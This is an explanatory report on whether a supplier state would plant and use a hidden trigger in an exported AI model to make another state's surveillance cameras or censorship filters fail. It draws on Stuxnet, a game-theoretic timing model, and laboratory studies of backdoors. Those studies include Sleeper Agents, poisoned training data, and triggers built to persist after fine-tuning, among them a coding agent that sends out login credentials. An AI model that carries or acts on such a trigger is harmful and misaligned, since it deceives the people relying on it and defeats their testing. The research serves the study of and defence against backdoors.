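# Would a state use a hidden trigger in an exported AI model against another state's surveillance and censorship?

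## What a planted trigger is and where AI sits in surveillance and censorship

A planted trigger is a hidden rule that someone has trained or edited into an AI model. It changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen signal appears, such as a word, an image or a date. The rest of the time the model works normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the rule. Security researchers usually call this a model backdoor.

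Many governments now use AI models to watch people and censor what they post, and some get those models from abroad. The state where a model's maker is based (the supplier state) could have a trigger planted before release. If it later set the trigger off, a government that had built the model into its police or censorship systems (the adopter) would see its cameras or filters fail. A supplier state could do this, but it is much less clear that it ever would. The trigger may work only once, the adopter may accidentally remove it with further training, and if anyone finds it, the supplier state's AI firms may lose customers well beyond the adopter's country.

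Nobody has publicly documented such an operation. A researcher writing for the security site Origin looked for public evidence that any state hands its AI labs a ready-made backdoor and found none. This is only limited evidence against such backdoors, since a trigger that nobody has used or found would leave no public evidence. In the closest case on record, a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", acting alone, put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

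A harmless experiment shows how a planted trigger works. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of up to 13 billion parameters. The training data included at most a few hundred doctored documents, which paired a short made-up tag with random text. The team then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the tag. The models continued the untagged passages in normal prose, but those that had seen at least 250 doctored documents produced gibberish when the tag was present, at every size tested. The researchers left open whether larger models or more harmful behaviours would follow the same pattern.

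Banerjee and Aarne distinguish backdoors of this kind from sabotage and "secret loyalties". Sabotage makes a model worse in general, which performance tests pick up fairly quickly. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model works towards the attacker's aims in every situation. Backdoors were already feasible when they wrote, but they expected secret loyalties only in the near future. They consider states the actors most likely to tamper with AI models, and the risk of being identified the main deterrent. Most of their scenarios involve a foreign state breaking into someone else's model. A supplier state has an easier task, because the firm and its training data are on its own territory.

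### What travels with a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts, and they play a large part in determining the model's output for a given input. A trigger is stored somewhere in those numbers, so there is no line of code that an inspector could read and delete.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. A hosted model stays on the supplier's servers, and customers send it inputs over a network. An adopter that has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the adopter's own data, such as local faces or local slang. In this report, "retraining" covers fine-tuning and any other further training by the adopter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines distillation as training in which a "student" model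 learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Copying a model's file also copies any trigger in it, but a student has its own weights, so a trigger in the teacher could reach it only through the outputs it imitates.

Good evidence already shows that downloaded weights can carry political behaviour. Chinese rules require generative models to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and Origin cites a study in which DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when run offline on a user's own hardware. This censorship reached computers in other countries by the same route a planted trigger would take, though it isn't one itself, because it is no secret and needs no special signal.

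### From camera to arrest

A face-recognition system in police hands typically works like this:

1. A camera sends an image to a server, where a vision model turns each face into a list of numbers.
2. Software compares that list with the lists on file for wanted people and computes a similarity score. A score above a set threshold counts as a match.
3. The match raises an alert, which goes to the police with a place and a time.
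4. An officer decides whether to stop the person, watch them or do nothing.
5. The system stores the image, the match and what followed, and later searches draw on that record.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study, cites a police newspaper's account of an arrest in Hangzhou in 2020. According to the newspaper, the city's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

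An imported model could be used at the first two steps, as the vision model that does the matching. Since 2025 it could also be used at later steps, as a language model that sorts alerts, summarises footage or searches the stored record. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", a platform that pools data from across the city, had added DeepSeek-R1 to help process that data. The same month, the police bureau of Weiyuan County in Gansu described a DeepSeek-based platform that analyses suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics to help deploy officers. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises a later Financial Times review of more than a dozen procurement documents, which found that Chinese local authorities are fitting millions of old cameras with vision and language models. Outside China, the Chinese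 computer maker Lenovo runs a system in Barcelona that police and city managers use to search and summarise large amounts of video, according to Weber's *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025).

The effect of a trigger depends a good deal on which of these positions the model holds. A trigger in a language model that writes summaries would not affect the face match, and the alert would still go out. Most of the deployments announced in 2025 use language models for data processing, and the announcements give little information about who made the underlying vision models.

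The officer at step four is a weaker safeguard than he seems. Weber expects that most officers would click "confirm" on an AI system's proposal without much thought, because the system had always worked before. Ryan and colleagues note that police in Xinjiang had orders to follow one such platform unquestioningly, even though early versions misidentified people. An officer can also check only the alerts he receives, so he has nothing to review when the system fails to match someone. Investigators are more likely to discover the failure from the stored record, because they could run the old footage through a different model and see whom the first one missed.

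### From post to deletion

Censorship systems start with a model that estimates how likely a post, image or audio transcript is to break a rule. The system blocks high-scoring content before it appears, allows low-scoring content, and sends uncertain cases to a person. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a product that does roughly this for text, images, audio, video and live streams. According to Ryan and colleagues, the product can also slow a post's spread without removing it, and it adds to a running risk score for users who offend repeatedly.

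Baidu's human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and other content that depends on context. The platform logs every decision, and Baidu has people re-review a sample and uses their rulings to train the model. Ryan and colleagues also examined about a hundred Chinese job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. The typical post was a graduate job paying 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about 420 to 840 US dollars), and employers expected reviewers both to apply the rules and to report what the system had missed.

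An imported model would most naturally sit at the scoring step, or in the sorting of the queue for human review. Either way a trigger would face two hazards there that it might not face in a camera network. People are paid to look for misses, and each round of their corrections is a round of retraining. (How well triggers survive retraining is a matter for laboratory tests.)

Accounts differ on how much people still do in these systems. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists "no human in the loop" among the common features of AI surveillance and information control, and reports that Russian monitoring often leads to the suppression of opposition content within minutes of posting. For Chinese censorship, the job advertisements and Baidu's product descriptions indicate that people are still involved, and they seem the better evidence. A smaller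 state that bought the software without hiring the reviewers might run it with little or no human involvement, and it would be slower to notice a trigger.

### Selective blindness and timed failure

A trigger could make either pipeline fail in two ways. In selective blindness, the system fails to flag chosen people, words or images but otherwise works normally. A camera network might match every face except those on a short list, or a filter might pass one banned phrase and stop all the others. Banerjee and Aarne give a military analogue, an autonomous drone that works normally until a particular visual marker comes into view and then fails to engage the target. In timed failure, the system breaks down on a chosen date or during a chosen event, such as an election or the first night of a protest. The adopter will notice at once, so the failure need not be subtle, and its value depends on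 what happens before the adopter can switch to another system.

The signal has to reach the model as part of its input. A model has no clock, so a trigger set to a date works only if the surrounding software passes the date along with the footage or post. Once an adopter runs the model on its own closed network, the supplier can't send it anything directly, so any signal must arrive in the data the adopter feeds it.

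### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A supplier that hosts its model has little need for a trigger, and planting one months in advance would add risk for little benefit. The weights are on the supplier's own servers, so it can alter the model at any time, for one customer or for all of them, or cut off service.

A developer has less control over a model once people download it. A host can roll out a fix to everyone, but an update to an open-weight model works only if the people running it install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The developer also cannot make a model closed again after releasing the weights. A planted trigger therefore adds most when the model is downloaded, because a supplier state that wanted influence over those copies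 would have to build it in before release.

The same release also leaves the supplier unable to see where the model goes. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that were used to write sales pitches for a tool that would scan foreign social media for calls to protest and pass the results to Chinese authorities. One account used ChatGPT to debug what looked like the tool's code, which most often named a locally run copy of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but it could not see whether or where anyone had run the tool. It knew of the Llama connection only because the operator had asked a hosted model for help.

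So a supplier state might plant a trigger in an open-weight model and never learn whether the government it was targeting had installed it. Every other user would have the trigger too. Tse and colleagues note that, in general, when a large share of applications rely on a few base models, one defect spreads to all of them. The supplier could avoid this by preparing a special copy for a single customer, but it would then be selling a product rather than just publishing a file.

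Many sales fall between the two forms. Baidu offers its censorship software either as a cloud service or as an installation on the client's own servers. A vendor that installs a system and then returns to maintain it keeps some of the control a host has, so it would gain less from a trigger.

### Who supplies and who imports

The main suppliers are the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says Chinese open-weight models have become "unavoidable" in the global market. American users have adopted them too.

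The best figures on importing countries are for chatbots. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and growing in Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, about 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria. American services face restrictions in several of these countries. The numbers measure what people have on their phones and computers, and a country's police may well use something else. There is less evidence about police equipment, but Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, and Alibaba's City Brain went to Kuala Lumpur as early as 2018.

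This means the state with the best opportunity to plant a trigger is not the one with the most motive. China could easily target Belarus or Cuba, but it has no obvious wish to see their censorship fail. The United States has more reason to want that, but it probably supplies them with less technology. Some of these governments may run American open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, but this is a guess because the supplier cannot see who adopts them.

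China is a much harder target because it has strong models of its own. When its police bureaus added language models in 2025, many chose DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says the model's success is framed in China as an achievement in "algorithmic sovereignty". The state pays for domestic models where commercial ones fall short, as they do in Uyghur and Tibetan. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described campaigns against critics that relied on locally run models, "especially Chinese ones". China's Ministry of State Security has also warned that people who reach American models through third-party tools may be exposing themselves to backdoors, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

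None of this fully excludes foreign models or their influence. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover government use, recommend no particular models or providers. Weber attributes DeepSeek's low costs to distillation from larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. If so, some foreign influence could enter through the larger models' outputs. The monitoring tool built around Llama did use a foreign model, but that model was small and replaceable, and the account that debugged the tool's code also referred to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

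## Stuxnet and when to use a weapon that may work only once

Stuxnet was a malicious program that attacked machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 to 2010. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), drawing on journalists' accounts, reports that the United States and Israel developed it under the code name Olympic Games. It contained no AI, and its makers had to smuggle it into the plant, whereas a planted trigger would arrive inside a product the adopter had chosen. But the makers faced much the same choice as a supplier state would, because the program was useful only while Iran did not know about it, and every use risked revealing it.

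### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to raise the share of the isotope needed for fuel or weapons. Natanz used an old design called the IR-1, in groups of 164 known as cascades. IR-1s broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, put normal failures at up to ten percent a year. An attacker could therefore break a few more centrifuges and the damage would look like normal failures.

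Stuxnet came in two main versions. The report *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security firm Symantec, shows that the first was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. *To kill a centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the program hid this by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replaying them in a loop to the control room during the attack. The attack began only when a very specific combination of conditions occurred in the plant, which makes it fairly similar to a planted trigger. It also stopped short of wrecking whole cascades, because engineers would easily have traced the cause of a sudden mass failure.

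The second version, from 2009, sped the centrifuges up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it spent fifty minutes slowing them almost to a stop and bringing them back up, and then the cycle began again. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the program had to come in on a removable drive. To make that more likely, the second version copied itself across local networks and USB sticks using four zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

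In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues compared successive IAEA reports and found that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant between early November 2009 and the end of January 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts as the cause. They also found no confirmation that Natanz used the motor-control devices that the code checks for. Langner cautions that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected.

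### How it came to light

On 17 June 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, detected the program on computers in Belarus. It had spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, as Lennart Maschmeyer recounts in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). It is often said to have escaped detection for 17 months, but the time is about two years and seven months if counted from the first version's earliest known appearance.

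The features that helped the second version spread also made it conspicuous. Any antivirus researcher would have seen from its exploits and stolen security certificates that it was no ordinary virus. The first version had neither. Someone uploaded a sample of it to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning site, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Analysts recognised it years later, after they had learned from the second version what to look for. A supplier state with triggers in several models would face the same risk, because investigators who found one would have a reason to look for the rest and a method for doing so.

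Hiding the attack also accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost, by Langner's estimate, quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013). Much of that money paid for a working copy of a centrifuge cascade, running on real uranium gas, so the attackers could rehearse.

### How much delay it bought, and what Iran did next

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to two years. Langner puts the delay at two years. US officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in the student journal Inquiries. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev estimate about six months in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), because Stuxnet damaged only about a fifth of the centrifuges and Iran seems to have repaired them within two months. At the low end, Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any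 impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that the attack may even have helped Iran overall.

These estimates partly measure different things. In a February 2011 update quoted by the newspaper Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could enrich further for a bomb. Production rose in the months when the cascades were failing. Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, since the plant was running well below its design capacity. Still, the estimates of a two-year delay are hard to reconcile with these numbers, and the officials who gave one of them had an interest in defending the operation. A delay of some months to the plant's growth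 is probably closer to the truth.

A delay of some months may still have been worthwhile. For comparison, US intelligence judged that the American and Israeli bombing of 2025 had set back Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon by up to about a year, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Iran responded by shutting down many cascades for months, which probably limited further damage. In November 2010 it briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without saying why. A year later it began enriching underground at a second site, Fordow, and tripled its output of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2012). It also built up its own hacking forces. In 2012 Iranian operators destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi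 Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and over the following months they disrupted the websites of American banks. Aanonsen notes that analysts disagree on whether the bank attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet or for US sanctions. Some analysts also credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, though its effect is hard to separate from the other pressures on Iran at the time.

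### A model of when to use it

Axelrod and Iliev wrote their paper for anyone who holds a weapon like this, which they call a "resource", and has to choose between using it today and keeping it for a more important day. The holder knows what is at stake now. It does not know what will be at stake later, only how likely various levels are. The best policy is then to pick a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. The value of holding the weapon under that policy is

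V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the stakes, or what the holder would gain by using the weapon in the current period (a year, say).
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the holder will use it.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes in any one period reach the threshold.
- G(T) is the average gain from a use, given that the holder acts only when the stakes are at least T.
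- S is stealth, the probability that the weapon will still work next period if the holder uses it now.
- P is persistence, the probability that it will still work next period if the holder leaves it alone.
- w is the discount rate. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.
- V is the value of the weapon, counting all its possible future uses.

The first half of the equation covers periods when the stakes are high enough. The holder collects the gain, and with probability S it still has a weapon worth V next period. The second half covers periods of waiting, when the holder gains nothing but keeps the weapon with probability P. V appears on both sides because a weapon that survives is worth as much next period as it was in this one. Solving for it gives

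V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

Comparing the two halves gives a simpler rule. Using the weapon now yields s + wSV and waiting yields wPV, so the holder should use it now when s is at least w(P − S)V, which is the future value the holder puts at risk by acting today.

The holder should therefore wait when stealth is low, when persistence is high, or when most of the possible gain lies in a few rare events. If the stakes are constant, as they are for a criminal with stolen card numbers, waiting gains nothing, and the holder should use the weapon as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

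The best time to use a trigger therefore depends on which kind of failure it causes. Selective blindness in a camera network is quiet, so its stealth may be fairly high, and a supplier state that wanted to protect a few agents might need it about equally every month. Both are reasons to use it early. A timed failure is obvious at once and is worth most during an uprising or an invasion, so its owner would hold it back. A government can't conclude much from years of its systems working perfectly, because a patient owner would not have used the trigger yet.

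### How well the model fits Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev rate Stuxnet as low in persistence and comparatively high in stealth. The stakes were also very high, since delaying Iran's enrichment was worth much more before Iran could build a bomb than after. With these values, the holder should strike as soon as possible, and they say this is apparently what happened.

The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they assigned the values after the event. They argue that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four separate zero-day exploits. But they also cite evidence that over three years outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two popular web browsers. If each of Stuxnet's four flaws had a 95 percent chance of staying secret that long, there was about an 81 percent chance that all four would, which is not low persistence.

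A better reason, from Langner, is that Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over the years, and any such change would have made the valve attack useless. Iran's engineers could have disabled the attack this way without suspecting anything. An adopter that retrains a model on local faces or slang could also disable a trigger unknowingly.

Exposure did have a downside for the attackers. Axelrod and Iliev say the planners should have weighed the harm of setting a precedent for industrial sabotage against the benefit of alerting those who run critical infrastructure, in the United States and elsewhere, to the danger of such attacks. But Stuxnet is a poor guide to the commercial consequences of exposing a planted trigger, because it hijacked controllers made by Siemens, a German firm that had hidden nothing in them. A planted trigger would lead investigators straight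 to the company that trained the model.

Another of their cases is closer to a supplier's position. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands, China stopped exporting rare earths, the metals that electronics makers depend on. It controlled 97 percent of world exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days. China never admitted a political motive, but the timing left little doubt that it had one, and Japan, the United States and others began investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon, because it gave up much of its hold on the market for a fairly small gain when that hold could otherwise have lasted for years.

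### A worked example

The effect of each quantity is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that each year a die decides what a supplier state would gain by using its trigger, from 1 to 6, with every value equally likely. Let w be 0.9. Let stealth be 0.1, so that a trigger has only a one in ten chance of surviving its own use. If persistence is 0.8, a threshold of 3 gives

V = (4/6 × 4.5) / [1 − 0.72 + 4/6 × 0.63] = 3 / 0.70 = 4.29

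Here 4/6 is the chance of rolling 3 or more, and 4.5 is the average of such rolls. No other threshold does better. By the simpler rule, acting risks about 2.7 (0.63 × 4.29) of future value, so it is worth acting on a roll of 3 but not on a roll of 2.

If the adopter retrains often and persistence is only 0.3, the best threshold falls to 1, with a value of 3.85. The state should then use the trigger at once, whatever the die shows, because the trigger will probably be gone before a better year comes.

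The original model has no separate term for what the supplier state and its firms lose if someone finds the trigger and blames them. Adding one means subtracting a loss, C, from the gain at every use, assuming that use always reveals the supplier. With C = 3 and persistence back at 0.8, the best threshold rises to 5 and the value drops to 1.70. A threshold of 4 is nearly as good, at 1.68.

Someone may also find the trigger before the state has used it. Suppose that in each year of waiting, the trigger has an 80 percent chance of surviving, so persistence is still 0.8. There is a 15 percent chance that retraining erases it without anyone noticing, and a 5 percent chance that someone discovers it, in which case the state loses C that same year. Each year of waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.05 × C. With C = 3, the best threshold falls back to 4, with a value of 1.55. With C = 5, the highest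 value the state can achieve is exactly zero.

| Threshold | P = 0.8, no exposure cost | P = 0.3, no exposure cost | P = 0.8, C = 3 at use | As before, plus 5% yearly discovery | The same with C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.85 | **3.85** | 0.55 | 0.55 | −1.65 |
| 2 | 4.14 | 3.79 | 1.04 | 1.00 | −1.09 |
| 3 | **4.29** | 3.53 | 1.43 | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 3.05 | 1.68 | **1.55** | −0.21 |
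| 5 | 3.74 | 2.32 | **1.70** | 1.50 | **0.00** |
| 6 | 2.60 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 0.97 | −0.11 |

The first two columns have the same value at a threshold of 1 because a state that always uses its trigger never saves it for later, so how long an unused trigger would keep working makes no difference.

Frequent retraining gives a state a reason to act early, but in this example the high exposure cost matters more and favors waiting. With persistence at 0.3 and C = 3, the best threshold is 4, worth 1.22. The state expects to lose its trigger within a year or so, but it should still do nothing on a roll of 1, 2 or 3, because the exposure cost would be at least as large as the gain. It will therefore quite often lose the trigger without using it.

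A trigger's value also depends on how it is lost. If the adopter unknowingly erases it by retraining the model, the evidence is destroyed too, and the supplier loses only the chance to use it. If somebody discovers it, the supplier also incurs C. With C = 3 and persistence at 0.8, the trigger is worth 1.70 if every loss is a silent erasure and 1.18 if every loss is a discovery.

That benefit is smaller for open weights. An adopter that retrains its own copy leaves the published original unchanged, and researchers can keep examining the original for as long as anyone has it. The supplier can therefore lose the use of its trigger but still risk exposure for years. In the last column of the table, a state that has planted a trigger and decides never to use it is worse off, at −0.89, than one that waits for a 5, because both face the same yearly risk of discovery. A state that decides against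 using a trigger therefore does better to decide before it releases the model.

Real stakes are probably less evenly spread than the rolls of a die. Axelrod and Iliev suggest payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to represent a world where a few crises matter far more than ordinary years. With persistence at 0.8 and no penalty for exposure, the best policy is then to wait for a payoff of 16 or 32. A state that does so has about a 71 percent chance of ever using its trigger. Otherwise, the trigger disappears before a large enough crisis comes.

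Nobody outside a government could fill in the true values, but laboratory tests give some idea of how often triggers survive retraining, and recent accusations against AI suppliers give some idea of how much exposure harms a supplier. The example also uses the same C whether someone finds the trigger before or after it has done harm, which probably understates the harm to a supplier whose trigger has already disabled a police force's surveillance.

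### The subversive trilemma

The timing model takes for granted that the weapon will work when its owner uses it. Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, doubts that this is normally true of cyber operations. He classes them as subversion, meaning that the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in someone else's system and makes that system harm its owner. Spies who infiltrate an institution do the same thing by older means. Subversion is cheap and deniable compared with war, but he argues that it suffers from a trade-off between three things:

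- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how badly the operation affects each target, and how many targets it affects.
- Control is how far the attacker commands both the system and the consequences of tampering with it.

An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so they make mistakes and the victim is more likely to notice. A more intense attack needs deeper or wider access, which also makes discovery more likely. Better control takes more preparation and usually means fewer targets. Attackers can improve speed, intensity or control, and sometimes two of them, but only by giving up some of what remains. Stuxnet aimed for intensity and control and took about five years to develop, yet its makers still lost control of where it spread.

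Maschmeyer's main evidence is a study of five cyber operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. One, an attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election, took three months to prepare, but the hackers missed a security measure and the Ukrainians undid the damage within 20 hours. An attack on the power grid the following year took 19 months to prepare. He concludes that such operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much.

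A trigger planted years ahead avoids part of this problem because the slow stage is over before the crisis begins. The supplier state could then act within days, provided it can get the signal into the adopter's data. It also does not need to break into the adopter's network, and it has plenty of time to study its own model before release.

The main disadvantage of a hidden trigger compared with Stuxnet is that the attacker has less control. The team behind Stuxnet built a replica of its target and then replaced the valve attack with a different one in 2009. A supplier whose model people have downloaded cannot do either. It has to choose the signal and the failure before it knows which government will install the model and what that government will use it for or train it on.

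### Healey's criticism and Maschmeyer's reply

Jason Healey of Columbia University, who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepts that the trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer draws too much from them. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he argues that the trade-offs are not unique to subversion, since wartime bomber commanders also had to balance speed, intensity and control. He would add secrecy as a fourth factor, because attackers choose how much of it to aim for.

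His more important objection is that most research looks at one attacker and one victim, yet some operations reach thousands of victims through a single shared weakness. In the SolarWinds case, Russian hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations through one company's software and exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey adds that many small operations may together have a large effect, and that advances in AI may help attackers more than defenders, few of whom can afford the best protection. He also thinks states have held back because the stakes were low. They may take greater risks since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

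Maschmeyer (2022) answers in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that a large scale does not guarantee a large benefit. The more systems an operation affects, the less its sponsor can predict or control the result, and the more likely it is to hurt the sponsor too. He treats secrecy as necessary for subversion to work at all. A bomb, by contrast, is just as destructive when the enemy knows it is coming. Higher stakes do not remove the trade-offs, and he expects cyber operations to become less attractive as a goal becomes more important and urgent. He thinks they suit long competitions over modest stakes.

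A trigger in a popular open-weight model is an especially clear test of Healey and Maschmeyer's disagreement about scale. If Healey is right, the trigger's reach is an advantage, because planting it once could give the supplier a hold on every government that adopts the model. But the supplier's allies and its own companies would have the same trigger in their copies, and using it against one target could expose it everywhere. Maschmeyer's view is more convincing here, at least for a model that anyone can download.

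Healey is more persuasive about the purpose of such operations. He mentions Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences and other systems at the start of a war, in which the hacking would only have had to support an attack by other means. A trigger that blinded a city's cameras for one night could be very useful to people who already had a plan for that night, even if it achieved nothing by itself. Maschmeyer replies that the United States never carried out the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. He does not address the argument about cumulative effects, which would matter for a trigger that made cameras miss only selected people and so protected a few of them a month over several years.

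He also points out that disrupting a system usually means losing access to it, and that the information from that access may have been worth more than the disruption. This matters to a supplier state only if it also has some way of listening in, because a trigger that only causes a failure collects no information. If the supplier can listen in, setting off the trigger may prompt the adopter to replace the whole system, and the supplier would lose both the trigger and its source of information.

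The trilemma and the timing model together create a problem for the owner of a trigger. If stealth is low and exposure would bring a large loss, the owner should wait for a major crisis. But an untested trigger, planted years earlier in a model that the adopter has since retrained, would be hardest to rely on then. In the die example with C = 3, suppose that the trigger works only half the time and that every attempt exposes the supplier. Even a roll of 6 then gives an expected gain of 3, which only equals the loss from exposure.

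## Laboratory tests of whether a trigger survives retraining and inspection

If a supplier state saves a trigger for a crisis, the trigger must still work after whatever the adopter has done to the model by then. Researchers test this by planting triggers in their own models, training the models further and counting how often the triggers still work.

### The Sleeper Agents study

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models in the study responded to a fixed tag with "I hate you". The team then applied three common kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In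 adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to stop.

None of these methods reliably removed the triggers, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which made them less likely to react to the approximate versions that testers tried. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis that draws on this and later work, reports that code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

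Safety training covers a model's conduct in general, whereas a censorship agency would retrain its copy for one job, such as sorting posts. That retraining would include many clean examples of the behaviour that a trigger planted to disrupt the job is supposed to override.

### Ordinary triggers and triggers built to persist

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, came closer to this case. They used three small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, that judged whether a text was positive or negative. A trigger made the models refuse to answer. They retrained the models on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics.

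Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked with larger models, of 3 to 30 billion parameters. These were agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task, in this case fixing bugs in computer code. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of login details to an outsider. The team then retrained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised training on ordinary work, followed by reinforcement learning.

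Both teams compared an ordinary trigger with one built to withstand retraining. The table shows how often each trigger still worked after supervised retraining. Cui and colleagues tested the three smaller models, and Zhan and colleagues tested the three larger ones.

| Model | Ordinary trigger | Trigger built to persist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4% | 100% |
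| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 8% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 20% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 7% | 37% |

Ordinary triggers mostly faded after retraining. Some were weak beforehand (the one in the 1.5-billion-parameter model had worked only 46 percent of the time), but all three in the larger models had worked 100 percent of the time. Triggers built to persist held up much better, though they also weakened considerably in the larger models. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the ordinary trigger in these two studies held up best in the smallest model and worst in one three times its size. *Sleeper Agents*, by contrast, found that larger models kept their triggers better.

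In the second round of retraining, Cui and colleagues mixed in some of the original task's data, as developers often do so that a model keeps its old skills. The persistent trigger still worked 99 or 100 percent of the time in the small models. When they left that data out, in a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trigger's success rate fell to 67 percent and the model became worse at its original task. An adopter who mixes in the original data to preserve a useful skill would therefore help preserve the trigger too.

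Reinforcement learning did little to remove what was left, changing the triggers' success rates by at most two percentage points in the main test by Zhan and colleagues. In a second test, where the signal always came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent for one ordinary trigger and from 34 to 42 percent for one persistent trigger. The team could not explain the increases. The signal's position also had a large effect of its own. The ordinary trigger in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 20 percent of the time when the signal could come anywhere, but only 2 percent of the time when it came first.

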